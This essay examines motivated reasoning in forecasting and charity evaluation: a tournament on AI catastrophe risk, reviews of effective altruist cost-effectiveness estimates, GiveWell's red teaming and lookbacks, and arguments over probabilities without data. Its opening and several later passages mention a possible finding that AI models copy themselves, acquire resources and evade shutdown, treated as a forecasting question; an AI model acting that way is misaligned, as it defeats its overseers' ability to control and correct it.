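The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift people's estimates. For each of the most promising, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes by 2030 and the probability of catastrophe if it was. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

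On this question, the disagreement between Blake and Yael was typical of the pairs. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and would raise it to 0.22 per cent if METR made such a finding. Yael, from the worried group, put it at 22.9 per cent and would move to 30.5 per cent if METR made the finding and 19.4 per cent if it did not. On average, they could expect the answer to bring their estimates about one percentage point closer, or 5 per cent of the distance between them. Most of that would come from a fall in Yael's estimate after a few years without such a finding.

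Part of this is arithmetic rather than closed-mindedness. A person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1 per cent therefore can't think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will ever be at 1 per cent. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1 to 1 per cent if METR made this finding, but thought the finding had only a 1 per cent chance of happening, compared with 25 per cent for the median worried participant.

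Some answers would drive people further apart. One question was whether at least three out of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley, who was worried, put the risk at 30 per cent and would lower that to 15 if they did. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. One sceptic, Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds. Yet for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their views. Deferring to peers could be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something, but it also lets errors survive when the whole group shares them.

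Participants even disagreed about how to interpret some evidence. If the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, ten participants would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their estimates. The worried group was divided six to five. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. When an event can be interpreted both ways, people can fit it to the view they already hold. These participants wrote down their interpretations in advance, which makes it harder to switch later.

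### Agreement about the next thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

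The sceptics gave several explanations for this gap of centuries. Some important tasks might still need people, just as self-driving cars could handle most driving long before they could handle all of it. Robots might lag behind. AI might stay a tool, or companies and governments might build it and then decide not to use it widely. The sceptics gave this last possibility a 20 per cent chance, compared with 4 per cent from the worried group.

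The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of AI-caused disasters over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives each group's medians, which don't have to add up to 100 per cent.

| When a disaster happens | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
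| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

A sceptic with a "p(doom)" of 0.12 per cent could thus also see about a 30 per cent chance of something terrible. Many in the sceptical group described themselves as concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Part of the public dispute is probably about which disasters count and by when, but loose definitions don't account for most of it. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100, a lower threshold than extinction, the median forecasts were still 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent in the sceptical group.

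Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would vanish within decades. The worried group thought it stranger to expect humans to live on safely beside something more intelligent, given that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Each group reasoned from a different reference class, or set of real past cases.

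*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, supports the same conclusion. In disputes about existential risk, people mostly disagreed about things they could not look up. Factual claims made up 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the points at the root of a disagreement. Causal claims made up 29 per cent of the premises and 40 per cent of those root points, and forecasts made up 11 and 26 per cent.

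Different starting points can explain the whole stalemate without any bias. They can also hide bias, because an outsider can't tell whether a person became worried after choosing large mammals as a starting point or chose them because of an existing worry. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement came from explicit argument, worldviews that are hard to put into words, or motivated reasoning.

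One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the worried group trusts long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI risk, which might be special pleading. Nobody had tested this. Another replied that people who predict a break with the past have to offer a theory, because they can't rely on precedent. The first commenter also thought the two groups had unequal motives, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1 to 2 per cent.

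That is a fair reason to examine the worried group's numbers closely, but the skeptics have motives too. Few people want to believe that their children will probably be killed, and a superforecaster's reputation rests on a way of thinking that this conclusion would call into question. We can't tell from these motives how much they changed anyone's estimate.

The sceptics' advance commitments may eventually provide a better test. They said they would become about ten times as worried if METR found an AI that copies itself, gathers resources and evades shutdown. If that happens by 2030 and they find reasons not to raise their estimates, it will be stronger evidence of confirmation bias than the failure to agree in 2023. The same applies to the worried participants if the deadline passes without such a finding and they don't lower their estimates, as they said they would.

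## What reviews of charity cost-effectiveness estimates found

Anyone with a charity's spreadsheet can recalculate its cost-effectiveness estimate now, whereas a forecast about 2100 can't be scored for decades. In 2021 Linch Zhang, who worked at the effective altruist research organisation Rethink Priorities, used reviews of such estimates to argue that motivated reasoning may be common in effective altruism. He quoted the medical-device consultant who had favoured his client at nearly every step, and saw no reason to think effective altruists were immune. They often have strong ideological reasons to prefer an answer before they study a question, and they get little feedback afterwards. People who argue publicly for a cause also tend to work on it already.

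Zhang predicted that if motivated reasoning is common, reviewers should find errors that lean towards the organisation's preferred conclusion, and deeper analysis should usually lower the estimate of how much good a project does. Errors alone wouldn't support his argument, since everybody makes them.

### The cases

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recommends charities that help animals. *Concerns with ACE research* (Halstead, 2018) examined an "optimistic" estimate of what undercover investigations of farms achieve. The estimate implied that each investigation turned 2.8 per cent of the people it reached vegetarian or vegan. At nine million people per investigation, that is about 250,000 converts, so one charity that ran 20 investigations a year would have created five million vegetarians and vegans annually. In surveys of what Americans actually ate, fewer than 1.5 per cent were vegetarian.

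ACE no longer relied much on that report, but it did rely on its own estimates for campaigns to change company policy, which made up about 90 per cent of the modelled impact of two charities it recommended. Halstead found that ACE had accepted the charities' claims about which companies they had persuaded, without checking with the companies or the press, and had then applied a discount that he called arbitrary. ACE gave only one sentence of support for its figure for how much cage-free policies improve hens' lives.

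Zhang thought ACE's errors leaned heavily towards high estimates. Most did, but one made estimates too low. ACE had valued several kinds of outreach as multiples of leafleting, and in 2017 it decided that leafleting was very slightly harmful. It kept the multiples, so it now rated teaching people about farm animals, which it had considered five times as good as leafleting, as five times as harmful. Halstead did not calculate a corrected total for any charity, so his review can't show whether Zhang's second prediction was right.

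80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, counts the careers it has changed. After its 2018 review, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy contacted some of the people behind the most valuable changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some credited it with a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two, according to its *Our mistakes*. Five of its top-rated changes failed the stricter standard it then adopted. 80,000 Hours also found that it had treated opportunity costs in a confused way, which had probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was.

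Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. In a 2015 fundraising document, it estimated that it would move $77 to top charities for every dollar it spent. It started with $344 million in pledges. It assumed that 4.8 per cent of members would leave or fall silent each year, which reduced the total to $122 million. Discounting future donations by 3.5 per cent a year reduced it to $69 million. Further adjustments included subtracting money that members would have given anyway.

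Zhang thought both discount rates were too low. Other effective altruist organisations at the time preferred current donations to later ones strongly enough to imply a rate of 10 to 20 per cent. If members gave the same amount every year for 40 years, using 10 per cent instead of 3.5 would cut the discounted total by about 54 per cent. He also noticed that the adjustment for members who would have given anyway interacts with the adjustment for members who leave. Suppose half of all members would have given anyway and never leave, while a fifth of all members do leave. Those who leave all come from the half that Giving What We Can persuaded, so only 30 per cent of the original members are both persuaded and still giving. Multiplying the half who were persuaded by the four fifths who stay would give 40 per cent.

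A commenter on the fundraising figures warned at the time that of 386 people who had joined before 2014, 186 had not reported their donations and 43 had fallen short of their pledge. Only 41 per cent could be shown to have kept it.

The later evaluation for 2020 to 2022 found, to the evaluators' surprise, that the average pledger's donations held steady or grew over time. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) used new data and found that they fell. Only about 30 per cent of pledgers were recording donations five years after they pledged, whereas an attrition rate of 4.8 per cent a year would leave 78 per cent. Pledgers don't have to record what they give, but surveys of those who had stopped recording found little sign that most were still giving. The 4.8 per cent rate, which Zhang had doubted, was probably much too low.

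Giving What We Can's estimate of the money it moves per dollar fell from $30 in 2020–2022 to $6 in 2023–2024, but most of that fall came from higher costs and fewer people pledging, not from this correction. The estimated value of one pledge fell from $24,000 to $15,000, which Whitfield attributes to new data and methods. An outsider's model in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* puts it back at $21,000 to $24,000.

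The evaluation also shows how far evaluators can slant an estimate. Whitfield's team recalculated the $6 figure using values a reasonable sceptic might choose for every input. They could defend each choice on its own, but together these choices reduced the figure to 90 cents.

Zhang gives less detail about his other three cases. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, paid a consultancy that shared its mission to study whether companies could mass-produce cultured meat. The results were much more positive than those of an earlier study by a more sceptical source, and Zhang thought the earlier study was more careful. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which prepares for collapses of the food supply, had published a cost-effectiveness estimate of its own work, and an unconnected reviewer's numbers were noticeably lower. The reviewer replied under Zhang's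 post that the impact was "still pretty large", and was amused to see a review he had called shallow described as "moderately rigorous". Effective altruists quickly welcomed Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, but a critic then examined several of its original recommendations and could not agree with any of them. Zhang suspected that people had wanted a climate charity they could mention without sounding weird. He had not checked the critic's sources, and he reported no revised estimate.

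### How much the pattern proves

Zhang acknowledged that this evidence was weak, since he had looked for cases that fitted his argument. He claimed only that the cases were consistent with widespread motivated reasoning. They don't show how often the same pattern would appear without any motive.

It would appear fairly often. The optimizer's curse predicts that the most impressive estimates will shrink on review, however honest the estimator, and Cotra followed up some of the career changes that 80,000 Hours had rated highest. First attempts may also be too high because they begin with the main benefit and leave the deductions for later. Giving What We Can's $344 million is a simple sum of pledges, and most of the later steps make it smaller. Someone who forgets a step will usually end up too high without having wished for anything. (People forget benefits too, but a benefit that nobody planned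 is harder to notice than a member who has stopped paying.)

Suppose reviews would lower 75 per cent of estimates for innocent reasons alone, and 90 per cent if motivated reasoning were common. Each lowered estimate then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of motivated reasoning being common. Three lowered estimates, if independent and fairly sampled, would raise a 50 per cent credence that it is common to about 63 per cent. If someone picked the three because reviews had lowered them, the credence should hardly change.

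Organisations that publish numbers are also the easiest to fault. The ALLFED reviewer thought the organisation was "uniquely transparent" rather than uniquely bad, as most groups working on the long-term future had published no estimate that a reviewer could lower. Effective altruists also reward criticism. One reader of Zhang's post noticed a strong urge to upvote any substantive comment criticising the movement, and attributed it partly to tribal identity.

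Another reader suggested that some of the organisations weren't very good. Incompetence explains errors, but it doesn't explain why they lean in one direction unless most of the things incompetent people overlook would lower the estimate, which may be the case.

Readers also offered counterexamples to Zhang's claim that organisations' evaluations of their own work rarely if ever come out negative. One commenter said that the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had decided that its early teaching had little effect and dropped much of it. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that whenever he examined a project to influence AI, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good.

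A year later, Zhang knew of no decision that his post had improved, and thought it had probably not been worth his time or his readers'. He also accepted two criticisms that people had sent him privately. The first was that a small core of people made the most important research and funding decisions, and few if any of his examples came from them. The second was that the movement's larger failures were probably things it had not done, which a review of published estimates can't find. He replied that private reasoning and inaction are very hard to criticise from outside. One reader disagreed with his assessment of the post, pointing out that 11 other forum posts had cited it and that people may change their minds without telling the author.

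Even if every review was right, the objection about who makes the decisions limits what the cases can show. A climate recommender's weak research is little evidence of whether the movement's largest funder chooses its grants well or badly.

### GiveWell pays its critics

Zhang knew less about global health and guessed that the biases were weaker there. GiveWell has since collected much more evidence in that field. In September 2022 it offered prizes for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates and received 49 entries. A researcher extracted 100 separate suggestions from them.

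One of the two winning entries proposed several changes to the analysis of chlorine dispensers, which let people disinfect water where they collect it. Together, the changes made the programme look less cost-effective, and GiveWell expected its estimate to move by roughly 5 to 10 per cent. Three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on well-being, had helped to inspire the contest with an earlier critique. They argued that the income gains from treating children for worms should fade over time. GiveWell expected the resulting adjustment to lower its deworming estimate by 10 to 30 per cent, and guessed that it would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. The adjustment appears in GiveWell's list of changes to its 2023 model.

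These corrections are in the direction Zhang predicted, but they are small. GiveWell did not expect the contest to add or remove any recommended charities. The changes may have been small because the contest covered only existing cost-effectiveness analyses. Arjmand, a GiveWell officer, explained that critiques of those would be relatively easy to review.

One entry, *GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness could be 6-7x higher*, claimed that GiveWell had left out most of the benefits of giving cash to poor people, including fewer child deaths. In 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate for the cash programme run by the charity GiveDirectly to three or four times the old figure (GiveDirectly, 2024).

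This upward correction is consistent with Zhang's first prediction, though it contradicts the second. GiveWell had not directed money to GiveDirectly since 2015, and used cash as the benchmark for everything else. A programme rated "ten times as good as cash" is only about three times as good if cash is worth three times as much. Underestimating cash had therefore made the charities that GiveWell did recommend look better. Counting the corrections in each direction isn't enough without knowing which answer the organisation would have liked.

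GiveWell also looked for flaws in its own work, a practice known as red teaming. In late 2023 about five researchers spent two weeks on each of its four top charities, which had together received more than a billion dollars on GiveWell's recommendation. Most of them had little experience of the programmes. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (GiveWell, 2024) lists four mistakes and ten neglected issues, and warns that the list may lean negative, which is probably true of any search for weaknesses.

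One mistake was GiveWell's assumption, based on trials about 30 years old, that only around 5 per cent of people would get a mosquito net without its campaigns. GiveWell now thinks that 25 to 30 per cent of young children would sleep under one anyway, which lowers its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 per cent. Accounting for overlap with another programme lowered the estimate for vitamin A supplements by about 15 per cent.

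The red team also worried that vaccination rates in Nigeria were already rising quickly, and that GiveWell was therefore overestimating the cost-effectiveness of a programme that pays parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. But researchers analysed ten years of surveys and found that the number of unvaccinated children was falling more slowly than GiveWell had assumed. This raised the estimate by 8 to 20 per cent.

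According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, the red teaming led GiveWell to make about $37 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million, out of roughly $340 million. Much of the increase came from finding that GiveWell had badly underestimated malaria in Chad. If wishful thinking had been the main problem, the red teaming should mostly have removed grants.

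### What happened after the money was spent

A reviewer can find a wrong formula or a missing factor in a spreadsheet, but can't tell from it what a grant achieved. In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare its forecast for a grant with what it believes happened. The figures below come from GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* and its June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*.

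| Programme | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for vaccination, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Vitamin A supplements, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Chlorine dispensers, Africa | About half of people use them | About a sixth |
| Mosquito nets, DR Congo | Child mortality down about 25% | About as forecast |

The vaccination programme did better mainly because it cost $20 per child instead of $40. Vitamin A did worse because fewer Nigerian children lacked the vitamin than GiveWell had thought, and more were already getting supplements. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports on another lookback, in which Fortify Health, a flour-fortification charity, had been far more cost-effective than expected. In a further lookback, a project to improve pneumonia treatment in Tanzania seems to have met its goals, though nobody can be sure what the government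 would have done without it.

That makes two grants much better than forecast, two much worse and two roughly in line. Six grants are too few to rule out a moderate bias, and GiveWell both chose which ones to examine and judged the results. The record is less even when weighted by money, because the dispensers received about $65 million, more than twice the combined total for the vaccination and vitamin A grants in the table. But one large error by GiveWell made its own work look worse. Twelve days after publishing the first lookbacks, it discovered that it had reported 27,000 deaths averted by all its vaccination funding when the correct figure was 45,000.

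The contest's winning entry had already reviewed the cost-effectiveness estimate for the dispensers. According to GiveWell's summary, its criticisms concerned which studies to include, the ages at which people die, the discounting and the costs, and together they changed the estimate by 5 to 10 per cent. None concerned the estimated number of people using the dispensers, which was wrong by a factor of three. That error was discovered partly by luck, when a separate study in Kenya overlapped with the programme and found much less chlorine in people's water than expected. GiveWell and the charity then paid for independent surveys, and GiveWell decided not to renew the grant.

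Julie Faller, a program director at GiveWell, attributed most of the gap between the charity's own monitoring and the independent surveys to staff who departed from the written procedure, for example in choosing households or reading the chlorine tests. She counted three or four biases that multiplied together. Four overestimates of 32 per cent each would roughly triple the estimated number of users. The staff may have wanted good results, or households with working dispensers may have been easier to reach.

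### Audits since 2021

To test Zhang's predictions properly, researchers would need to draw a random sample of effective altruist estimates, have outsiders redo them, and record the direction of every change. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest work is a series of reviews in which Giving What We Can examines a few charity evaluators at a time to judge whether donors can rely on them.

One result fits Zhang's first prediction well. The Happier Lives Institute had rated the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, below its own recommended charities. In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can redid that rating with assumptions the institute had used more recently for another charity, Taimaka. The foundation's estimated cost-effectiveness rose sharply, to roughly the level of the institute's top recommendation, though the new figure is very uncertain. The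 institute's earlier assumptions were therefore less favourable to the foundation, which is a rival evaluator's favourite. The institute may have wanted its own recommendations to rank higher, or it may only have neglected to update an old analysis.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* is less informative about bias. The reviewers declined to recommend a global health fund run by Founders Pledge, partly because it had too little internal review, but they thought the fund might still be as good as GiveWell's.

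Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also compared its method with GiveWell's on the same grants, and found in 2022 that the grants looked 18 per cent more cost-effective under its own method. That is close agreement for estimates of this kind, but the two organisations have worked together for years and read much of the same research, so they could easily share an error.

### When one option is best at everything

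In 2016, Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, described a warning sign that people can spot without checking any calculations. In his example, someone argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his listener says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis called it surprising and suspicious when the same choice is said to be best for both goals. The opera lover probably chose the opera first and found the welfare argument when he needed to defend his choice.

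If ten charities are ranked on two unrelated qualities, the charity that is best on one has a one-in-ten chance of being best on the other. With three unrelated qualities, the chance that one charity is best on all of them is one in a hundred. These chances are higher if the qualities are correlated, but by less than one might expect. If two scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the better of two charities on one score is also better on the other only two-thirds of the time.

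A reader of Zhang's post recognised the pattern in his own life. After deciding that only consequences matter, he started eating more animal products, reasoning that abstaining used up energy he needed for important work. He turned down requests for donations so he could save the money for better charities, and was shorter with people because he thought his time was valuable. Nearly every rough calculation gave the answer he wanted. When he looked harder, he realised he had never checked whether most of these trade-offs existed.

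Zhang had a similar worry about careers. People who work at effective altruist organisations tend to conclude that working at one does a great deal of good, which is also what they and their friends would like to believe. Zhang believed it too, and thought he had reached that view mostly on his own. Bias does not explain all of this agreement, because people who judge the work valuable are the ones who apply.

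Convergence can also occur without bias when one change improves every outcome at once. Halving the cost of reaching a child doubles what a vaccination programme achieves per dollar, whether one counts deaths, illness or future income. Good scores on several measures are also unsurprising if someone chose the option for its all-round record. And when several methods measure the same quantity, they should agree. Lewis's worry is about one option coming out best on different goals, so it doesn't apply to Kokotajlo's three similar dates for automated coding, though one can still ask who chose the inputs.

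Nets might also be among the best ways to make people happier, according to an estimate that used the Happier Lives Institute's assumptions. The institute had no reason to tilt those assumptions towards nets, whereas GiveWell, which has long recommended nets for saving lives, would have an obvious interest in that result.

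## Whether giving no number would be better

When people eventually tested the water, GiveWell learned that its figure for the use of chlorine dispensers was about three times too high. Nobody can run such a test on the chance that cryonics will work or that AI will cause human extinction. Some critics think people should stop putting probabilities on questions like these.

### Three arguments against numbers without data

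The statistician Philip Stark uses the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning something a meaningless number and then assuming the number must mean something because it is a number. He thinks a probability describes the world only if chance is really involved, as when a scientist draws a random sample, or if somebody has tested the model against data. One of his examples is a consultant's study of birds killed by turbines at a Californian wind farm. The consultant modelled whether each approaching bird hit the blades as an independent coin toss, although some birds of prey fly in groups. Stark thinks the precise coefficients from this analysis described the formula rather than the birds.

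He also denies that introspection is a form of measurement. Combining a gut feeling with measured data and calling both probabilities is like treating thinking hard about an object's weight as equivalent to weighing it.

Stark separates frequencies from probabilities by imagining a group of 100 people, one of whom will die next year. If you are in the group, you might say that your chance of dying is 1 per cent. If one of the 100 is named Philip, it would be silly to ask for the chance that you are Philip. Yet who dies may be no more a matter of chance than who is named Philip, for example if a killer plans to shoot the tallest person. But the question about the name is silly only because you know your own name. A credence is meant only to describe what someone knows, so a stranger who had to bet on which of the 100 was Philip could sensibly give each of them 1 per cent. A member of the group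 who did not know the killer's plan could likewise give each person a 1 per cent chance of dying.

In *Probabilities Without Measurements* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani objects that effective altruists replace missing data with beliefs and carry on calculating. He asks why they listen to some experts' credences and not to those of theologians who expect the end of the world. He also borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Masrani thinks this also rules out probabilities such as a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI, because forecasters can't distribute probability over events they can't yet conceive of.

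Popper's argument does not seem to rule out predicting that a discovery will happen. Predicting the content of a discovery amounts to making it, but someone can predict that there will be one without knowing what it is. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of an olympiad gold for AI were much too low, which suggests that such predictions are difficult but not that they are impossible.

Defenders of credences often reply that a rational person must have them. Suppose someone gives both a claim and its opposite a probability of 90 per cent. She should be willing to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and 90 cents for another that returns a dollar if it is false. She would then pay $1.80 and be certain to get back only $1. In *The Credence Assumption* (2021), Masrani answers that arguments of this kind assume from the start that a single number can represent the strength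 of every belief, which he does not accept. A person can refuse both bets, but she can't refuse every decision, since a donor, for example, must either buy mosquito nets or do something else with the money.

Masrani argues in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that people should propose ideas, criticise them, and act on whichever idea survives, spending more time on more important decisions. A friend objected that this makes it too easy to endorse whatever one likes, and Masrani replied that other people's criticism prevents it. But if the critics all want the same answer, they may criticise it less harshly than the alternatives.

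Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a narrower argument. They don't mind if academics forecast extinction or if companies use the forecasts. But they think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- **Past cases.** Car insurers have records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which records they use.
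- **A theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen.
- **A track record.** A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still have been right about other things.

Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no established theory, so the remaining way to justify a probability is the forecaster's track record. To show why that fails too, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion questions to tell from their Brier scores who was better. Even with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, it would take a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating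 rare events.

Far fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones. About 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability between zero and 1 per cent. The cautious forecaster would give each of those thousand events a probability of 1 per cent and expect ten to happen, but only about five would. So it is possible to find out whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. It is much harder to know whether a good record on ordinary rare events is any evidence of good forecasting about AI, and this part of the argument is stronger.

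Narayanan and Kapoor look only for reasons estimates might be too high, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. Yet they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

### What the defenders say

Scott Alexander, a blogger who also worked on *AI 2027*, compares made-up numbers with the usual alternative, intuition. His essay *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, reprinted in the collection *Science and Pseudoscience*, uses a problem about breast cancer screening. One per cent of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers, but also gives a false positive for 9.6 per cent of women without cancer. Many doctors guess that a woman with a positive result has about an 80 per cent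 chance of having cancer, but the correct figure is about 8 per cent.

Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and makes up a figure of 3 per cent. The calculation gives her 20 per cent, which is wrong but much better than 80 per cent. Even if her invented figure is 10 per cent, ten times too high, she gets 48 per cent.

The example suits Alexander's argument because the doctor has good data on the test and has to invent only one input. Someone estimating the chance of revival from cryonics has to invent nearly all the inputs, and so has far more room to shift the estimate toward the answer they want. Made-up numbers help most when a person already knows the structure of the problem and much of the data.

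Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once, such as people landing on Mars before 2050. Part of this dispute is about what a listener can learn from a probability. Stark quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who complained that believers in credences answer very different questions in the same way, giving a probability both that a fair coin lands tails and that the ancient mathematician Eudoxus had bigger feet than Euclid. A listener who hears "one half" cannot tell whether the speaker understands the process, knows nothing about it or has not bothered to think.

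Alexander responds that a probability does not describe how much information someone has, and does not have to. A person who must bet once, on either the coin or the feet, has no reason to prefer one bet to the other. The difference in information matters if she can look for more evidence first. A portrait of Euclid's sandals might change her mind about the feet, but she is unlikely to learn anything that would move her from one half on the coin. She can report the probability and say separately how much she knows. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that probabilities for unique events are acceptable in principle. They object to these particular estimates and to governments acting on them.

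Zhang, the critic of charity estimates, also considered whether effective altruists should stop making them. He thought that by 2021 most of the movement outside global health already had. He found this suspicious, because effective altruists would object if some other charity asked donors to ignore the numbers and trust its intuition and knowledge of the local context. Zhang thought it was even easier to mislead people with words than with numbers, since a verbal judgement is harder to check. Rabi, for instance, could dispute Fermi's "remote possibility" only after Fermi had said that remote meant ten per cent.

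A decision can also imply a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If money is all that matters, a government that rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.2 per cent. Stark would not accept the calculation, because he doubts that all costs and benefits belong on one scale. He prefers to rank risks, or ask how best to spend, say, $10 million on strengthening a building against earthquakes. But to answer that question, engineers still have to judge which kinds of damage are more likely.

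### What rounding a forecast costs

Replacing stated probabilities with words can discard useful information. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and several colleagues took 888,328 forecasts about world politics from the Good Judgment Project and rounded them into coarser categories, including those that US intelligence analysts use for expressions such as "unlikely" and "very likely". When they scored the forecasts again, the rounded versions were consistently less accurate. The loss did not depend on extreme forecasts or short time horizons.

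One can estimate the size of such losses with the Brier score. Moving a well-calibrated forecast by some amount adds the square of that amount to its expected score. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and someone rounds each to the middle of one of seven equal categories. The average expected score worsens from 0.167 to 0.168, or by about 1 per cent. But if a forecaster knows enough to say 2 per cent, rounding her forecast to 7 per cent, the middle of the lowest category, worsens her expected score by about 13 per cent.

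For rare disasters, this way of measuring the loss can be misleading. A word such as "remote" covers both a risk of 0.01 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent. Rounding the first up to the second adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but multiplies the estimate of expected deaths by a hundred.

Friedman's result is strong evidence that numerical forecasts contain information that vaguer categories lose. But the forecasters had already thought in numbers before he and his colleagues rounded their answers, so the study does not show how well the same people would have reasoned in words. It also used questions that were soon resolved, and nobody has shown that the difference between a 2 and a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 contains any information.

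### Asking who will win and who is more likely to win

The wording of a question can affect how much people's wishes influence their answers. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, showed 269 students part of a close basketball game. A coin toss assigned each student a team, and students whose team won would get a candy bar. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Some students then had to say which team would win, and others which was more likely to win. Both groups could answer only "red" or "white".

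The two questions are logically almost the same, but 75 per cent of the students who made a prediction chose their own team, compared with 49 per cent of those who judged which team was more likely to win.

A second experiment used an endurance race between two athletes, one of whom led throughout. Again, 82 per cent of people predicted that the athlete they were assigned would win, whereas 68 per cent thought he was more likely to win than his rival. Almost all of the difference came from people assigned to the athlete who was behind. Of these, 82 per cent predicted that he would win, but only 44 per cent thought he was more likely to. A six-point scale gave about the same result as a choice between two answers.

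Park and colleagues think people hear a request for a prediction as partly a request for a hunch, which lets hope influence the answer more. They mention a study of oil exploration in which many experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30 per cent.

This is decent evidence for asking "how likely is it?" instead of "will it happen?" It is weaker evidence for asking for percentages, because the likelihood judgements that Park and colleagues compared with predictions were verbal choices or points on a short scale. Participants in the race experiment later gave estimates from 0 to 100 per cent, and these did lean towards their own athlete, although some participants had already predicted that he would win and may have wanted to be consistent.

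### Whether precise numbers sound too credible

Stark worries, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, that a number will persuade people even when little evidence supports it. Experiments give this some support. In 2014 the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer reported that people take a precise estimate as a sign that the speaker is confident, and prefer to rely on those who give one. This is often sensible, since someone who says that a town has 41,300 inhabitants has probably looked it up, but it misleads people when the speaker has made up the extra digits.

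But advisers don't need to fake certainty to be believed. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons found in 2018 that people disliked advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving probabilities or ranges. This is reassuring about honest forecasters, though an adviser who knows nothing can also say "about 12 per cent" and avoid the penalty for admitting ignorance. The experiments used fairly ordinary questions, so they don't show how much authority a precise figure gains in a debate about human extinction.

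Stark describes how elaborate calculations can also impress people. A report on climate change and the American economy estimated its effects on crime, deaths and crops in US counties up to 2099. It advertised that the work had taken more than 200,000 hours of processor time. Extra computing can show what follows from assumptions, but not that they are right. Stark's students repeated a related analysis of temperature and crime separately for the eastern and western halves of a single Californian county and got significantly different results.

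A number can also convey little. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve that description for a figure about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Yet without the 15 per cent, nobody would have noticed how differently she and they were using the word "optimist".

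### With feedback and without it

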